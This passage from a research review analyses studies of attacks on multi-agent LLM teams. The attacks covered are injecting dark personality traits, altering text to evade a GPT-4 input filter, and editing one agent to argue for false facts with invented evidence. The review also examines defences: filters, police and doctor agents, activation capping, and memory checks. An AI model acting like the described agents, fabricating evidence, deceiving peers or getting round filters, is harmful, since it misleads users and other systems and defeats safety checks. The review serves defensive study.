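The traits account for nearly all the danger on harmless tasks. Without them, process danger was 3.3 percent (2 of 60 tasks), and the public jailbreak produced none. A jailbreak stops a model from refusing harmful requests, but it doesn't prompt the model to add harm to harmless ones.

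The traits alone, however, were not enough to make the agents misbehave together. Without the inducement instruction, which tells agents to stay in character, at least one agent was still dangerous in 85.0 percent of harmless tasks, but both were dangerous in round one in only one of 60 tasks. The paper's emphasis on "dark psychological states" understates the effect of this ordinary instruction. The instruction also raised the test score from 58.82 to 85.04, so the score partly reflects how strongly the prompt is worded to keep agents in character.

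Zhang and colleagues conclude that the system-prompt attack works better against a team than the input attack. On harmless tasks, this was true only by round three, when joint danger was 21.6 percent for the system-prompt attack and 15.0 percent for the input attack. In round one, joint danger was 38.3 percent for the input attack and 16.6 percent for the system-prompt attack. The order may have changed because a system prompt is present at every turn, while the user's request falls further back in the transcript.

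These percentages are best compared only with one another. In round one on dangerous tasks, the combined attack on AutoGen gave a joint danger rate of 38.4 percent in the subset and 13.6 percent in the full set, with the same model. The subset's different mix of categories can't explain the gap. About 90 of the 659 tasks in the full set had joint danger, and even if all of them were in the smallest categories, drawing five tasks from each category would give an average rate of about 23 percent. Either the results vary a good deal from run to run or something in the setup differed.

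### Do agents correct themselves?

In the main experiments, joint danger mostly fell as the conversation went on. Zhang and colleagues call this "self-reflection" and suggest that dangerous content builds up in the agents' memory until it triggers the model's safety training. They did not test this explanation, which would have required varying the amount of dangerous content in memory while holding everything else constant.

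The high-frequency attacks come closest to testing whether harmful text triggers refusals, since they add more of it to the transcript with every turn. If it does, joint danger should fall faster under these attacks. It did on dangerous tasks, where joint danger under the combined attack fell from 44.6 percent in round one to 3.1 percent in round three with repetition, and from 38.4 to 21.5 percent without it. Repetition had the opposite effect on harmless tasks. Joint danger fell from 38.3 to 15.0 percent under the ordinary input attack, but only from 68.3 to 53.3 percent under the high-frequency version. The decline on harmless tasks looks more like an instruction losing influence as newer messages accumulate.

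Joint danger did not always decline either. In the subset, the combined attack on harmless tasks produced rates of 38.3, 40.0 and 41.6 percent over the three rounds. With GPT-4 as the agents' model, the rates on dangerous tasks were 36.9, 38.4 and 40.0 percent, and with Google's Gemini Pro on harmless tasks they were 41.7, 43.3 and 45.0 percent. Each increase amounts to only two tasks, so the rates were roughly flat, but they should have fallen if the agents were correcting themselves.

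"Self-reflection" also suggests that an agent reconsiders its own behavior, but joint danger can fall without that, because only one agent has to stop. One CAMEL transcript fits the description: the assistant goes along with two harmful instructions and refuses the third. In an AutoGen transcript, the planner turns a harmless project into a deceptive one, the assistant refuses at once, and the reply to the assistant accepts the refusal. The assistant had done nothing harmful to reconsider. Its good behavior seems to have influenced the other agent, a kind of spread the study wasn't designed to examine.

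### Model size and test scores

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the combined attack with different models behind the AutoGen agents. They conclude that among open models the danger increases with size, because larger models are better at adopting the injected traits. Llama 2's results on harmless tasks support this, with process danger rates of 35.0 percent for the 7-billion-parameter version, 63.3 percent for 13 billion and 93.3 percent for 70 billion. On dangerous tasks, however, the rates were 67.7, 90.8 and 64.6 percent, so the largest version had a slightly lower rate than the smallest.

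One plausible explanation is that a larger model follows the description of its personality more faithfully but may also be better at recognizing a request it should refuse. These abilities would have opposite effects on a harmful task, while a harmless task requires only the first. Three sizes of one model family can't establish this explanation, but they are enough to show that the general claim is too broad.

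The researchers also claim that the personality test indicates how safely an agent will behave, but it is a poor indicator across models. The table lists seven of the models they tested, ordered by score on harmless tasks.

| Model | Test score | Process danger (%) | Joint danger, round 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 103.27 | 63.3 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99.29 | 83.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 98.62 | 100.0 | 61.6 |
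| Gemini Pro | 97.43 | 95.0 | 41.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85.04 | 100.0 | 38.0 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 69.99 | 35.0 | 5.0 |
| Claude 2 | 53.00 | 73.3 | 13.3 |

The two models that scored highest on the test had agents that almost never acted dangerously together. GPT-4 Turbo and the older GPT-4 scored less than a point apart, but their agents misbehaved together in 0.0 and 61.6 percent of tasks, respectively. On dangerous tasks, GPT-4 Turbo scored 99.57 on the test, yet both agents were dangerous in round one in only 2 of 65 cases. A model can evidently describe itself as a villain in a questionnaire and still decline to act as one. At least one GPT-4 Turbo agent did something dangerous in 83.3 percent of the harmless tasks, but the other agent never joined in during the same round.

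The evidence for the test comes from GPT-3.5 agents in the four frameworks, where Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between an agent's score and whether its behavior was dangerous. The correlation is statistically significant but moderate, accounting for about 17 percent of the variation (0.41² ≈ 0.17). They acknowledge that its strength varies, with the scores of safe and dangerous agents separating clearly in AutoGPT but overlapping a good deal in CAMEL and MetaGPT.

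The correlation also doesn't show that a harmful "state of mind" causes harmful acts. The injected text raises both the score and the danger, so the two would be correlated across a mix of attacked and unattacked agents even if neither affected the other. A fairer test would compare agents under the same attack to see whether those with higher scores behave worse. They may not, since the low-scoring agent in AutoGPT was dangerous in most harmless tasks. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless based one of their defences on the score, in which a second model rewrites the system prompt of any agent that scores too high.

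## PsySafe's defences: input filters, a doctor agent and a police agent

Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of defence against trait injection. An input filter blocks suspicious requests before any agent reads them, and a police agent criticizes dangerous replies during the conversation. Before the conversation starts, a doctor agent gives every agent the personality test and rewrites the system prompts of those that score badly. The researchers ran all the tests on AutoGen with GPT-3.5, using the 125-task subset and the combined attack on the user's request and the system prompts.

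The table gives the percentage of tasks with process danger, and with joint danger in the first and last rounds.

| Defence | Harmless: process | Harmless: joint, round 1 | Harmless: joint, round 3 | Dangerous: process | Dangerous: joint, round 1 | Dangerous: joint, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 98.4 | 38.4 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4 filter | 83.3 | 41.6 | 38.3 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
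| GPT-4 filter, altered input | 100.0 | 36.6 | 40.0 | 89.2 | 29.2 | 26.2 |
| Llama Guard filter | 98.3 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 49.2 | 26.2 | 13.8 |
| Police agent | 100.0 | 41.6 | 15.0 | 98.4 | 38.4 | 4.6 |
| Doctor agent | 21.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.2 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The rates without a defence supersede the lower, rising ones given earlier for the same attack on harmless tasks.

### Filters on the user's input

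One filter was GPT-4, asked to judge whether an input was dangerous. The other was Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to classify unsafe prompts and replies. On dangerous tasks, GPT-4 blocked 95.0 percent of inputs and Llama Guard 49.2 percent.

On harmless tasks, the GPT-4 input filter blocked only 10 of 60 inputs and Llama Guard only one. All 50 conversations that GPT-4 let through contained dangerous behavior, so process danger was 83.3 percent. Joint danger in round one fell from 50.0 to 41.6 percent. This drop of about one-sixth matches the share of inputs that GPT-4 blocked, so the filter did not reduce danger in the conversations it let through.

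Both filters look for dangerous requests. A dangerous task contains one, such as a request for malware. In a harmless task, such as creating a platform where historians can share animations, the only harmful part of the input is a description of the agent's character, which contains no request. To catch it, a filter would have to predict that the description will change how the agent does an unrelated job. The attack added the same traits to both kinds of task, so the gap between 95.0 and 16.7 percent suggests that GPT-4 was reacting mostly to the request.

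The combined attack is also a fairly easy test for a filter, because half of the injected text is in the user's request. An attack that places traits only in the system prompts would bypass the filter, and it still made at least one agent dangerous in every harmless task.

The researchers then altered the attack text to get it past the GPT-4 filter, whose detection rate fell from 95.0 to 6.2 percent on dangerous tasks and from 16.7 percent to zero on harmless ones. A filter built on a language model has to read the attacker's text, so the text can manipulate it as well as the agents it protects.

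The altered inputs also give a rough idea of how much the rates can change without any defence. The filter blocked none of the harmless tasks, yet joint danger in round one was 36.6 percent instead of 50.0, a difference of eight tasks. Either the alteration weakened the attack or the results vary that much between runs. PsySafe doesn't report how often the filters block ordinary requests, so their false-alarm rate is unknown.

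In later tests on messages between agents, An and colleagues found that a small trained classifier and a method that marks off untrusted text also performed poorly, and that injections from one agent to another were harder to detect than injections from a human. After each step, their own defence removes anything in an agent's state that the task doesn't require. In principle this could work against injected traits, since an agent programming a web application doesn't need a description of its moral character.

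### Criticism from a police agent

The police agent checks the two agents' replies for safety and corrects them. The project page calls this an "online" defence because it works while the agents talk.

The police agent criticises dangerous replies only after they are made, so process danger stayed at 100 percent on harmless tasks and 98.4 percent on dangerous ones. Its effect appears in later rounds. On harmless tasks, joint danger fell from 41.6 percent in round one to 15.0 percent in round three with the police agent, but only from 50.0 to 45.0 percent without a defence. On dangerous tasks, joint danger was 38.4 percent in round one with or without the police agent, but by round three it was 4.6 percent with it and 21.5 percent without.

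Zhang and colleagues again credit "self-reflection", but an agent may stop because another one objects, without reconsidering anything. The agents' test scores on harmless tasks fell slightly, from 85.04 to 79.66.

Whether criticism in later rounds prevents harm depends on what the agents can do. If they are drafting a document, a correction in round two can still prevent harm, but if the first agent has already deleted files or sent a message, the criticism comes too late. To prevent that kind of harm, a police agent would have to approve each action before the software carries it out, and PsySafe does not test that arrangement.

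### Rewriting system prompts with a doctor agent

The doctor defence is a loop that runs before the agents start work:

1. Every agent takes the 12-item personality test.
2. If an agent's score is too high, the software sends its answers and its system prompt to the doctor agent.
3. The doctor writes a new system prompt that keeps the agent's job and tasks, turns negative traits into positive ones and adds further positive traits.
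4. The agent takes the test again, and the loop repeats until its score falls below the pass mark of 20.

This was by far the most effective defence on harmless tasks. Process danger fell from 100 to 21.6 percent (13 of 60 tasks), and the two agents were never dangerous together. On dangerous tasks, process danger fell from 98.4 to 26.2 percent.

Treated teams were not quite as safe as unattacked ones. Unattacked AutoGen teams had process danger in 2.0 percent of harmless tasks and 31.2 percent of dangerous ones, although those rates come from the full set of tasks, not the subset. The doctor therefore seems to have brought the agents back to normal on dangerous requests but not on harmless ones.

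It is less clear why the doctor worked so well. It rewrites only the system prompt, and the combined attack also puts the dark traits into the user's request. If the doctor had merely cleaned the system prompts, the result should have resembled that of the input attack alone, which produced process danger in 100 percent of harmless tasks in the same subset. The positive traits may have counteracted the harmful request, in which case the doctor does more than clean the prompts. Alternatively, the request may not have contained the attack text. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether it did. An experiment that added positive traits to unattacked system prompts before an input attack would help to decide between these explanations.

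### The pass mark of 20

The pass mark does not fit the published scores. Scores start at 12, and each "describes me somewhat" answer adds 4 points, so a score below 20 allows at most one such answer and no "definitely me" answers.

No team in the published results comes close; even unattacked teams averaged at least 26. After treatment, the AutoGen agents averaged 44.23 on harmless tasks and 41.20 on dangerous ones, equivalent to seven or eight "somewhat" answers. If the loop ran as described, no agent should have started work with such a score.

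The researchers may have taken the published scores at a different time from the doctor's tests. The doctor tests an agent before it acts, when it may have read only its new system prompt. If the published scores come from a test after the agent had read the attacked request, they could be much higher. The software may also have stopped after a fixed number of rewrites, whether or not the agent had passed. The discrepancy remains unexplained because the paper's appendix includes the doctor's instructions but mentions neither possibility, and it gives no scores from inside the loop or count of rewrites.

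With a cutoff score of 20, PsySafe's doctor agent would probably treat most healthy agents as contaminated. A higher cutoff, such as 50, would separate unattacked AutoGen agents from those under the combined attack, but it would miss agents like the low-scoring but dangerous one in AutoGPT.

### What the doctor needs and what it costs

The doctor agent needs to read and change every agent's system prompt. A company that runs all the agents can allow this, but it is hardly possible when they belong to different owners.

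The doctor agent's defence also depends on the harm being in the system prompt. If the harm is in the model's parameters, a new prompt may hide it without removing it. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) used narrow fine-tuning, a small amount of further training on one kind of example, to create models with antisocial tendencies. The doctor would also miss the false facts that Ju and colleagues edited into an agent's model, since a personality test does not cover facts.

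Finally, the agent's answers have to match its behavior. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models standard personality questionnaires, then tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and conformity. Only about 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and only 52 percent of those went in the direction found in humans, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Instructing models to be agreeable strongly changed their questionnaire answers but had almost no effect on how readily they gave in to a user's opinion.

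The study looked at ordinary traits and mild behaviors, while PsySafe's much more forceful descriptions clearly changed what agents did. The study is therefore stronger evidence against the doctor's test than against trait injection. An attacker can also easily defeat the test by adding an instruction to answer it innocently. Zhang and colleagues did not test agents that hide their traits.

Each prompt rewrite adds model calls. An agent that needs three rewrites takes the test four times, so a team of two such agents needs eight tests and six rewrites before it starts. That makes 14 model calls, compared with six messages in the AutoGen conversation itself. Rewriting may also make the agents' work worse, since a new prompt could lose instructions they need, but PsySafe does not measure how well treated teams did their work.

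### Screening first, then watching behavior

The closest successor to PsySafe's doctor agent comes from medicine. In *MedSentry*, Chen, Zhen and colleagues (2025) built teams of five GPT-4o agents, replaced one agent in each team with a "dark-personality" agent, and gave the teams harmful medical requests from a set of 5,000. The dark-personality agent invented citations, fabricated evidence and falsely claimed that other experts agreed with it.

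A separate enforcement agent gives the others a ten-item test drawn from questionnaires on the Dark Triad and psychopathy. A score above 60 marks an agent for closer monitoring, but the enforcement agent isolates it only if it then does something dangerous, such as fabricating data or coercing others.

This corrects a weakness of PsySafe's doctor, because a healthy agent with a bad score is not penalised unless it misbehaves. It helps less with an agent that scores well but behaves badly, since the test decides which agents get priority. Chen and colleagues report that the defence restores safety to nearly the level of an unattacked team. By default, their experiments had one altered agent and a single round of debate, so an agent that waited before misbehaving would not have shown up.

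### Reminding agents of their original traits

The doctor treats agents that an attacker has already altered. Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, tried to protect unaltered agents from the harmful influence of other agents. In over 3,500 games, three agents played five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or a similar game in which a player can gain by betraying the others. Either all three had the same neutral instructions, or one was neutral, one benevolent and one malicious. Before and after play, the researchers measured the neutral agent's agreement with statements about 12 traits.

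They compared two defences in the mixed games. One repeated the agent's system prompt before each reply. The other added statements expressing traits that the agent had shown strongly before the game, such as agreeableness. The table gives the change in Machiavellianism, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | All neutral | Mixed | Mixed, prompt repeated | Mixed, prompt and traits repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
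| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.14 | +0.25 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | +0.06 | +0.36 | +0.45 | +0.04 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | −0.09 | −0.08 | +0.07 | −0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The difference between the first two columns is the effect of the changed company, which was large for Llama, moderate for DeepSeek and negligible for the other two. Across the ten social and antisocial traits and four models, the trait reminders did better than repeating the system prompt in 33 of 40 cases.

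Repeating the prompt often made matters worse. Chang and colleagues say this is because a system prompt leaves out much of a model's character. But their neutral prompt told the agent it was a competitive player, so repeating it may have made the agent more competitive. Repeating a prompt that asked for honesty might have had the opposite effect.

The evidence that the reminders work is also partly circular, because the reminders and the test questions came from the same collection of statements. An agent that has just read that it values kindness will probably agree that it does. For three of the four models, agents with trait reminders won more often than those with repeated prompts, so the protection did not worsen their play. The method could backfire on an agent that an attacker has already altered, since the traits the agent shows before the game would include the harmful ones.

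### Steering traits inside the model

Other researchers have changed traits without using text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text) of three open models while each played 275 characters and while each answered as its usual self. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gives a direction that measures how close the model is to its normal assistant character. Their defence, *activation capping*, raises any activation that falls below a set floor along that direction.

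Lu and colleagues report that capping reduced harmful replies, including replies to jailbreaks that give the model a new persona, without reducing the model's abilities. Capping doesn't rely on the model's answers about itself, and it could work whether the harmful traits come from a system prompt, a request or another agent's message. It should interfere little with most team roles, because ordinary job roles such as analyst and reviewer are close to the assistant end of the scale. But Lu and colleagues tested single models, not teams, and capping requires access to a model's internals, which customers of commercial models don't have.

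*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) later showed that floors set with English text do not carry over to other languages. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that suppressing an injected persona barely reduced the success of role-play jailbreaks, while strengthening refusal more than halved their success. Closing the gap required both.

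Adding good traits can even make a model easier to jailbreak. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports that when personas were added through activations, the easiest to jailbreak on one model was a persona with socially desirable traits, ahead of a Dark Triad persona. In Llama 3.1 8B, the direction for conscientiousness points away from the direction for refusal, so making the model more conscientious also made it less likely to refuse.

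Changing every agent may also fail to change how the group behaves. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) describes groups of agents whose conversations narrow to a small range of ideas. The researchers steered Llama 3 8B agents away from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever came before, and this substantially reduced the bias in individual tests. But the conversation still narrowed when they put the steered agents back into the group.

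## False knowledge passed on through persuasion and shared memory

In the chatroom experiment by Ju and colleagues, the altered agent behaved normally except that it was wrong about a fact. Every agent had harmless instructions, so the others almost certainly picked up the false claim from the conversation. This makes the study a cleaner test of spread than *Evil Geniuses* or *PsySafe*.

### One altered agent in a chatroom

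The experiment imitates a platform that hosts agents from many developers. The platform controls the system prompts, so an attacker can only tamper with a model before submitting it. Ju and colleagues first trained the model further so that its replies were longer and gave more supporting evidence, real or invented. They then edited a small part of its parameters to replace one stored fact with a false one, for example that Kenny Lofton played football instead of baseball.

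By default, five agents talked for three rounds and the altered agent spoke first. Each had a randomly chosen name, gender, personality, speaking style and set of hobbies, and the platform prompted all of them to discuss the subject of the altered fact. The agents ran on Vicuna 7B, LLaMA 3 8B or Gemma 7B.

The researchers took 1,000 false claims from each of two standard collections, CounterFact and zsRE. They also had GPT-4 write "toxic" versions, meaning demeaning or inflammatory falsehoods, such as that Lofton is a beggar or that a man who died of tuberculosis died of a drug overdose. The study did not test whether agents pass on dangerous instructions.

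The main measure is the share of claims for which an agent gives the false answer. The last column of the table comes from a later test with saved conversations, described below.

| Model and claims | Altered agent alone (%) | Altered agent after chat (%) | Unaltered agents after chat (%) | Agent reading saved chats (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, CounterFact | 98.6 | 62.7 | 42.3 | 40.5 |
| Vicuna, zsRE | 90.1 | 53.6 | 43.3 | 31.5 |
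| Vicuna, toxic CounterFact | 97.0 | 24.7 | 15.3 | 3.8 |
| Vicuna, toxic zsRE | 52.9 | 15.4 | 10.7 | 9.7 |
| LLaMA 3, CounterFact | 80.6 | 79.5 | 38.4 | 40.4 |
| LLaMA 3, zsRE | 73.0 | 44.0 | 22.2 | 26.0 |
| LLaMA 3, toxic CounterFact | 44.6 | 36.9 | 15.2 | 17.2 |
| LLaMA 3, toxic zsRE | 52.9 | 14.8 | 9.8 | 7.3 |
| Gemma, CounterFact | 93.4 | 61.7 | 50.9 | 50.7 |
| Gemma, zsRE | 66.2 | 50.1 | 40.3 | 27.7 |
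| Gemma, toxic CounterFact | 49.6 | 24.5 | 18.0 | 20.8 |
| Gemma, toxic zsRE | 32.9 | 16.9 | 11.0 | 7.4 |

After three rounds, the unaltered agents gave the false answer for 22 to 51 percent of the ordinary claims and 10 to 18 percent of the toxic ones. Ju and colleagues list the rate before the chat as zero, but in a separate test the same models gave the false answer to 1.0 to 5.2 percent of the ordinary questions without any prompting. The true starting rate is therefore slightly above zero, but the conversation clearly caused most of the change.

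The unaltered agents also influenced the altered one. Alone, the altered Vicuna agent gave the false answer for 98.6 percent of the CounterFact claims, but after talking to four unaltered agents it did so for 62.7 percent. On the toxic version, its rate fell from 97.0 to 24.7 percent.

Ju and colleagues credit the models' safety training for the lower spread of toxic claims. Toxic claims could also spread less because some of them make no sense. One, for example, places the mountain Aconcagua in "dumpster diving". Others, such as the one about a drug overdose, are as believable as the ordinary claims. Comparing the spread of these two kinds of toxic claims could help separate the explanations, but the researchers give only overall rates for each toxic collection.

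### Persuasion, speaking order and group size

Before the chatroom tests, the researchers gave false answers directly to single agents. On CounterFact, Vicuna accepted the false answer 47.7 percent of the time when it was simply asserted and 87.1 percent of the time when an agent had added invented evidence. Gemma accepted 96.0 percent of the bare assertions, which left little room for invented evidence to raise the rate.

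In the chatroom experiments, persuasion training raised the adoption of false claims among unaltered Vicuna agents from 23.1 to 42.3 percent on CounterFact, but for LLaMA 3 and Gemma it added only two to four percentage points on either collection of ordinary claims.

Agents in these tests adopted the false claim less often in conversation than alone. A lone agent that read the claim with agent-written evidence adopted it in 87 to 97 percent of CounterFact cases, compared with 38 to 51 percent in the chatroom. The altered agent did not always argue for its claim, which may explain part of the gap, but the unaltered agents also heard one another's correct answers.

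The results by group size fit this explanation, as a single altered agent had less effect on larger groups. With Vicuna on CounterFact, adoption was 45.8 percent in a group of two, 42.3 percent in a group of five, and 28.8 percent in a group of ten.

With all three models, agents adopted the claim most often when they spoke in random order. Ju and colleagues suggest that a varying order prevents the others from settling into suspicion of the altered agent, but they did not test this. They also say that the altered agent is more persuasive when it speaks first than when it speaks last, because early messages frame the discussion. Vicuna and Gemma agents did adopt the claim more often when the altered agent spoke first (42.3 against 31.2 percent for Vicuna, 50.9 against 21.9 for Gemma), but LLaMA 3 agents did so more often when it spoke last (49.5 against 38.4).

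### Checking that the altered agent still works normally

An altered agent would be easy to spot if it became noticeably worse at everything else, so Ju and colleagues tested each model before and after the alteration on MMLU, a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Vicuna scored 48.50 before and 48.51 after, and LLaMA 3 scored 66.59 both times.

Gemma's score was also stable, at 13.71 and 13.72, but guessing among four options would give about 25. The scoring method probably failed to read many of its answers, so the check is weak evidence about Gemma.

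The study also asked about neighbouring facts, which the edit should not have changed. Unaltered Gemma agents answered 32.1 percent of these questions correctly on their own and 20.0 percent after the CounterFact chats, while the other two models improved. Discussing one false claim may therefore have worsened Gemma's answers to related questions too.

### How much harm does the conversation add?

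The chatroom study has no comparison with a group whose members answer separately and then vote. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) includes such a comparison. It comes from the University of Göttingen, so it is related work and not part of the Chinese series. None of its agents tries to deceive, but some receive a false passage with the question, as an agent might after a bad web search.

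Three agents debated questions on common sense, morality and general knowledge for up to five turns, and none, one, two or all three of them read the false passage. The agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B. The baseline was the majority answer from three copies of the same model that never saw one another's answers. The same number of copies read the passage as in the debate. Any difference between the debate and the baseline therefore comes from interaction, apart from small differences in settings.

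A worked example shows why the baseline matters. Suppose a copy answers correctly with probability a = 0.8 if it hasn't read the false passage and b = 0.2 if it has. If the copies answer independently and there are two possible answers, the majority is right with these probabilities:

- no copy misinformed: a³ + 3a²(1 − a) ≈ 0.90
- one misinformed: a² + 2a(1 − a)b ≈ 0.70
- two misinformed: b² + 2b(1 − b)a ≈ 0.30
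- all three misinformed: b³ + 3b²(1 − b) ≈ 0.10

When one of the three copies is misinformed, the group is still right 70 percent of the time because the other two usually outvote it. A debate that reached 70 percent accuracy would look robust to misinformation even if the discussion had contributed nothing.

Becker and colleagues found similar results. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the baseline. On moral questions, it was less accurate than the baseline for all three models, by 0.07 to 0.12 when the agents voted. The misinformed agent sometimes persuaded others whom a vote without discussion would have protected.

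Debate helped when most agents were misinformed, raising accuracy by up to 0.24 over the baseline under voting. It sometimes helped even when all three agents had read the false passage, so correction by an agent that hadn't read it can't be the whole explanation. Llama 3.3 gained much less than the other two models and did worse than the baseline on common-sense questions. Most of the loss in accuracy came from the false passage itself. When every agent had read it, accuracy after debate was 0.16 to 0.45 lower than that of a single agent that hadn't.

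The study also found that an uninformed agent that disagreed with a misinformed one was no more likely to switch to its answer than to that of any other agent it disagreed with. The false answer spread because the misinformed agent disagreed with its peers much more often, so they had more chances to switch. Other agents adopted its answer in 24 to 62 percent of cases when it spoke last and in 0 to 17 percent when it spoke first.

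These results are compatible with those of the chatroom study because the two studies measure different things. Becker and colleagues scored the whole group's answer, whereas Ju and colleagues scored each unaltered agent, which would rarely have given the false answer without the conversation. The group's answer matters most if a team votes and then disbands, but whether each agent adopted the false answer matters more if the members go on to act separately or save what they heard.

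The Göttingen debates also used the passages most likely to mislead, which two other models had confirmed supported a wrong answer. On the two-option tasks, these passages lowered a single agent's accuracy three to seven times as much as the unconfirmed passages did.

### Saved conversations

An unaltered agent's model does not change during the chat, so the false claim affects it only while the conversation is part of its input. To test whether the effect could outlast the chat, Ju and colleagues split each conversation into 15 passages, one for each agent in each round, and put them into a searchable store. Only one conversation in a thousand concerned any given question.

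An agent then answered the question with up to ten retrieved passages and no other record of the chat, so it was in the same position as an agent that had never entered the chatroom. Depending on the model and the number of passages, these agents gave the false answer for 18.5 to 50.7 percent of ordinary claims and 2.1 to 22.9 percent of toxic ones.

On CounterFact, the saved chats misled agents about as often as the original chat had, as the table shows. Vicuna answered 50.5 percent of these questions correctly without any context and 28.5 percent with ten passages. The saved record contains messages from both the altered agent and the agents that came to accept its claim, so a later reader may find several apparently separate sources that agree.

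Two Chinese studies from 2026 examined persistence in more detail. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026), led from Zhejiang University, tested whether a false belief survives when an agent keeps only a summary of the conversation. The study tested 13 models on 4,838 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, then after a scripted group had argued for a wrong answer, and finally in a new session with only the summary. The study measured the share of originally correct answers that became wrong.

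In a group of agents without special roles, GPT-5's rate fell from 27.4 percent in the conversation to 3.0 percent with the summary. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate hardly changed, from 53.3 to 49.4 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 61.7 to 85.1 percent. Summarizing a conversation can therefore remove a false belief or strengthen it, depending on the model.

The published figures for groups with assigned roles, such as an expert who endorses the false answer, are less reliable. GPT-5 answered 17.6 percent of questions wrongly when working alone, and with the summary it reportedly lost only 1.7 percent of its correct answers. If both figures cover the same questions, its error rate with the summary can't exceed about 19 percent, but the paper reports 39.3 percent.

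In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, a 2026 study led from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Yu, Wang and colleagues gave agents a private memory and a shared, searchable set of web pages. They instructed one agent to promote an invented claim, and it published an article supporting the claim in every round. The other five could accept the claim, reject it or remain uncertain, and any that accepted it also published articles supporting it.

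When asked directly, the ten tested models accepted at most 9.1 percent of the 540 claims. After ten rounds, they accepted between 33.7 and 96.0 percent, depending on the model and on which agents could message which others. The averages were 94.5 percent for Qwen3-32B, 50.4 for GPT-5.5 and 39.9 for Claude Opus 5.

In tests with two 8-billion-parameter models, the researchers then withdrew the promoting agent after round five. Five rounds later, acceptance was within 0.8 percentage points of its earlier level. But the agent's articles stayed in place, and the other agents searched for the exact wording of the claim and read the top three results. They probably kept finding the same false evidence, so the test can't show whether their memories alone would have sustained the belief. Acceptance also stayed high in a version where the deceived agents published nothing, so it didn't depend on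 them republishing the claim.

The invented claims are also easier for models to accept than the false claims in the chatroom study. A false claim about Lofton's sport can conflict with what a model learned in training, but a claim about a nonexistent product doesn't, and the original web pages never mentioned the invented things. Still, the Qwen models accepted 82.4 percent of the claims the researchers designed to be impossible.

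### Warnings, corrections and checks on what agents store

Ju and colleagues proposed two defences but tested neither. One is a "guardian" agent that watches the conversation, checks claims against trusted outside sources and starts a discussion to correct errors. The other is a system prompt that tells agents to examine new information critically before accepting it.

Later results suggest that both should be used with care. Becker and colleagues tested a verifier agent that, unlike the proposed guardian, spoke only at the end of the debate, listing unsupported claims just before the vote. It never raised accuracy and twice lowered it. They attribute this to its timing, since the agents had already stated their answers.

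Warnings have given mixed results:

- In the Göttingen debates, one sentence saying that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 0.18 under voting when all the agents were misinformed. It had no significant cost when the information was true.
- In the Zhejiang study, a prompt telling GPT-4o to start from its own knowledge cut the share of correct answers lost in the conversation from 46.0 to 17.8 percent.
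- In the Hong Kong study, a reminder to think independently lowered acceptance only from 84.4 to 79.7 percent.

The difference probably depends on what the agent already knows. A warning can prompt it to rely on its own knowledge, but that doesn't help with an invented product.

Training an agent to resist false claims can also make it ignore good advice. Xu and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model only on examples of resisting false claims, and the share of correct answers it gave up when facing a group with assigned roles fell from 99.5 to 18.2 percent. But when the rest of the group was right, the trained model gave up 38.5 percent of its own correct answers. Adding examples of accepting good advice reduced this to 1.1 percent, while the share it gave up in response to false claims rose only to 21.5 percent.

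In *Investigating the Robustness of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Knowledge Conflicts*, a follow-up to the chatroom study, Ju, Wang and colleagues report that moderate conflicts between agents' knowledge helped a team work together, but too many sharply reduced its performance.

Corrections aimed at the specific claim worked better than general warnings. Yu and colleagues reduced acceptance to 57.1 percent by adding articles refuting the claim to the shared web, and to 27.8 percent by sending a correction directly to every agent. Both methods require someone to know that the claim is false, and the direct correction also requires a way to reach every agent that heard the claim or later reads a saved copy.

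Other researchers try to keep false claims out of storage. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) checks each fact before an agent saves it to memory, and reduced false entries by 31.8 and 26.6 percent on two sets of real conversations. It targets errors that the agent makes up, and would presumably miss a false fact that the agent's model holds, because the agent would probably repeat it consistently.

Shared memory is harder to protect because a check has to decide which agents to trust. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) found that rules based on agreement, consistency or the authority of the source each let some falsehoods through. A second source could help a claim get admitted even if it only copied the first. The saved chatroom conversations have the same weakness, since four agents repeating the altered agent's claim add no new evidence.

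Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, propose recording the evidence for each change in an agent's beliefs, where that evidence came from and whether its sources are independent. A separate check would reject poorly supported changes before the agent stores them or passes them on. The position paper, from the University of Liverpool, lists false alarms and scalability among the practical problems.

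## How the pattern of communication changes the spread

In the chatroom experiment, every agent read every message. Many teams are more restricted. A reviewer may hear only from the programmer, or a manager may carry messages between workers who never speak to each other. A group's *topology*, the pattern of who can send messages to whom, determines which agents a false claim can reach and how many other opinions those agents hear along with it.

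### Five common shapes

Researchers usually describe a group as a graph, with a point for each agent and a line between any two agents that can exchange messages. For six agents, the common shapes are:

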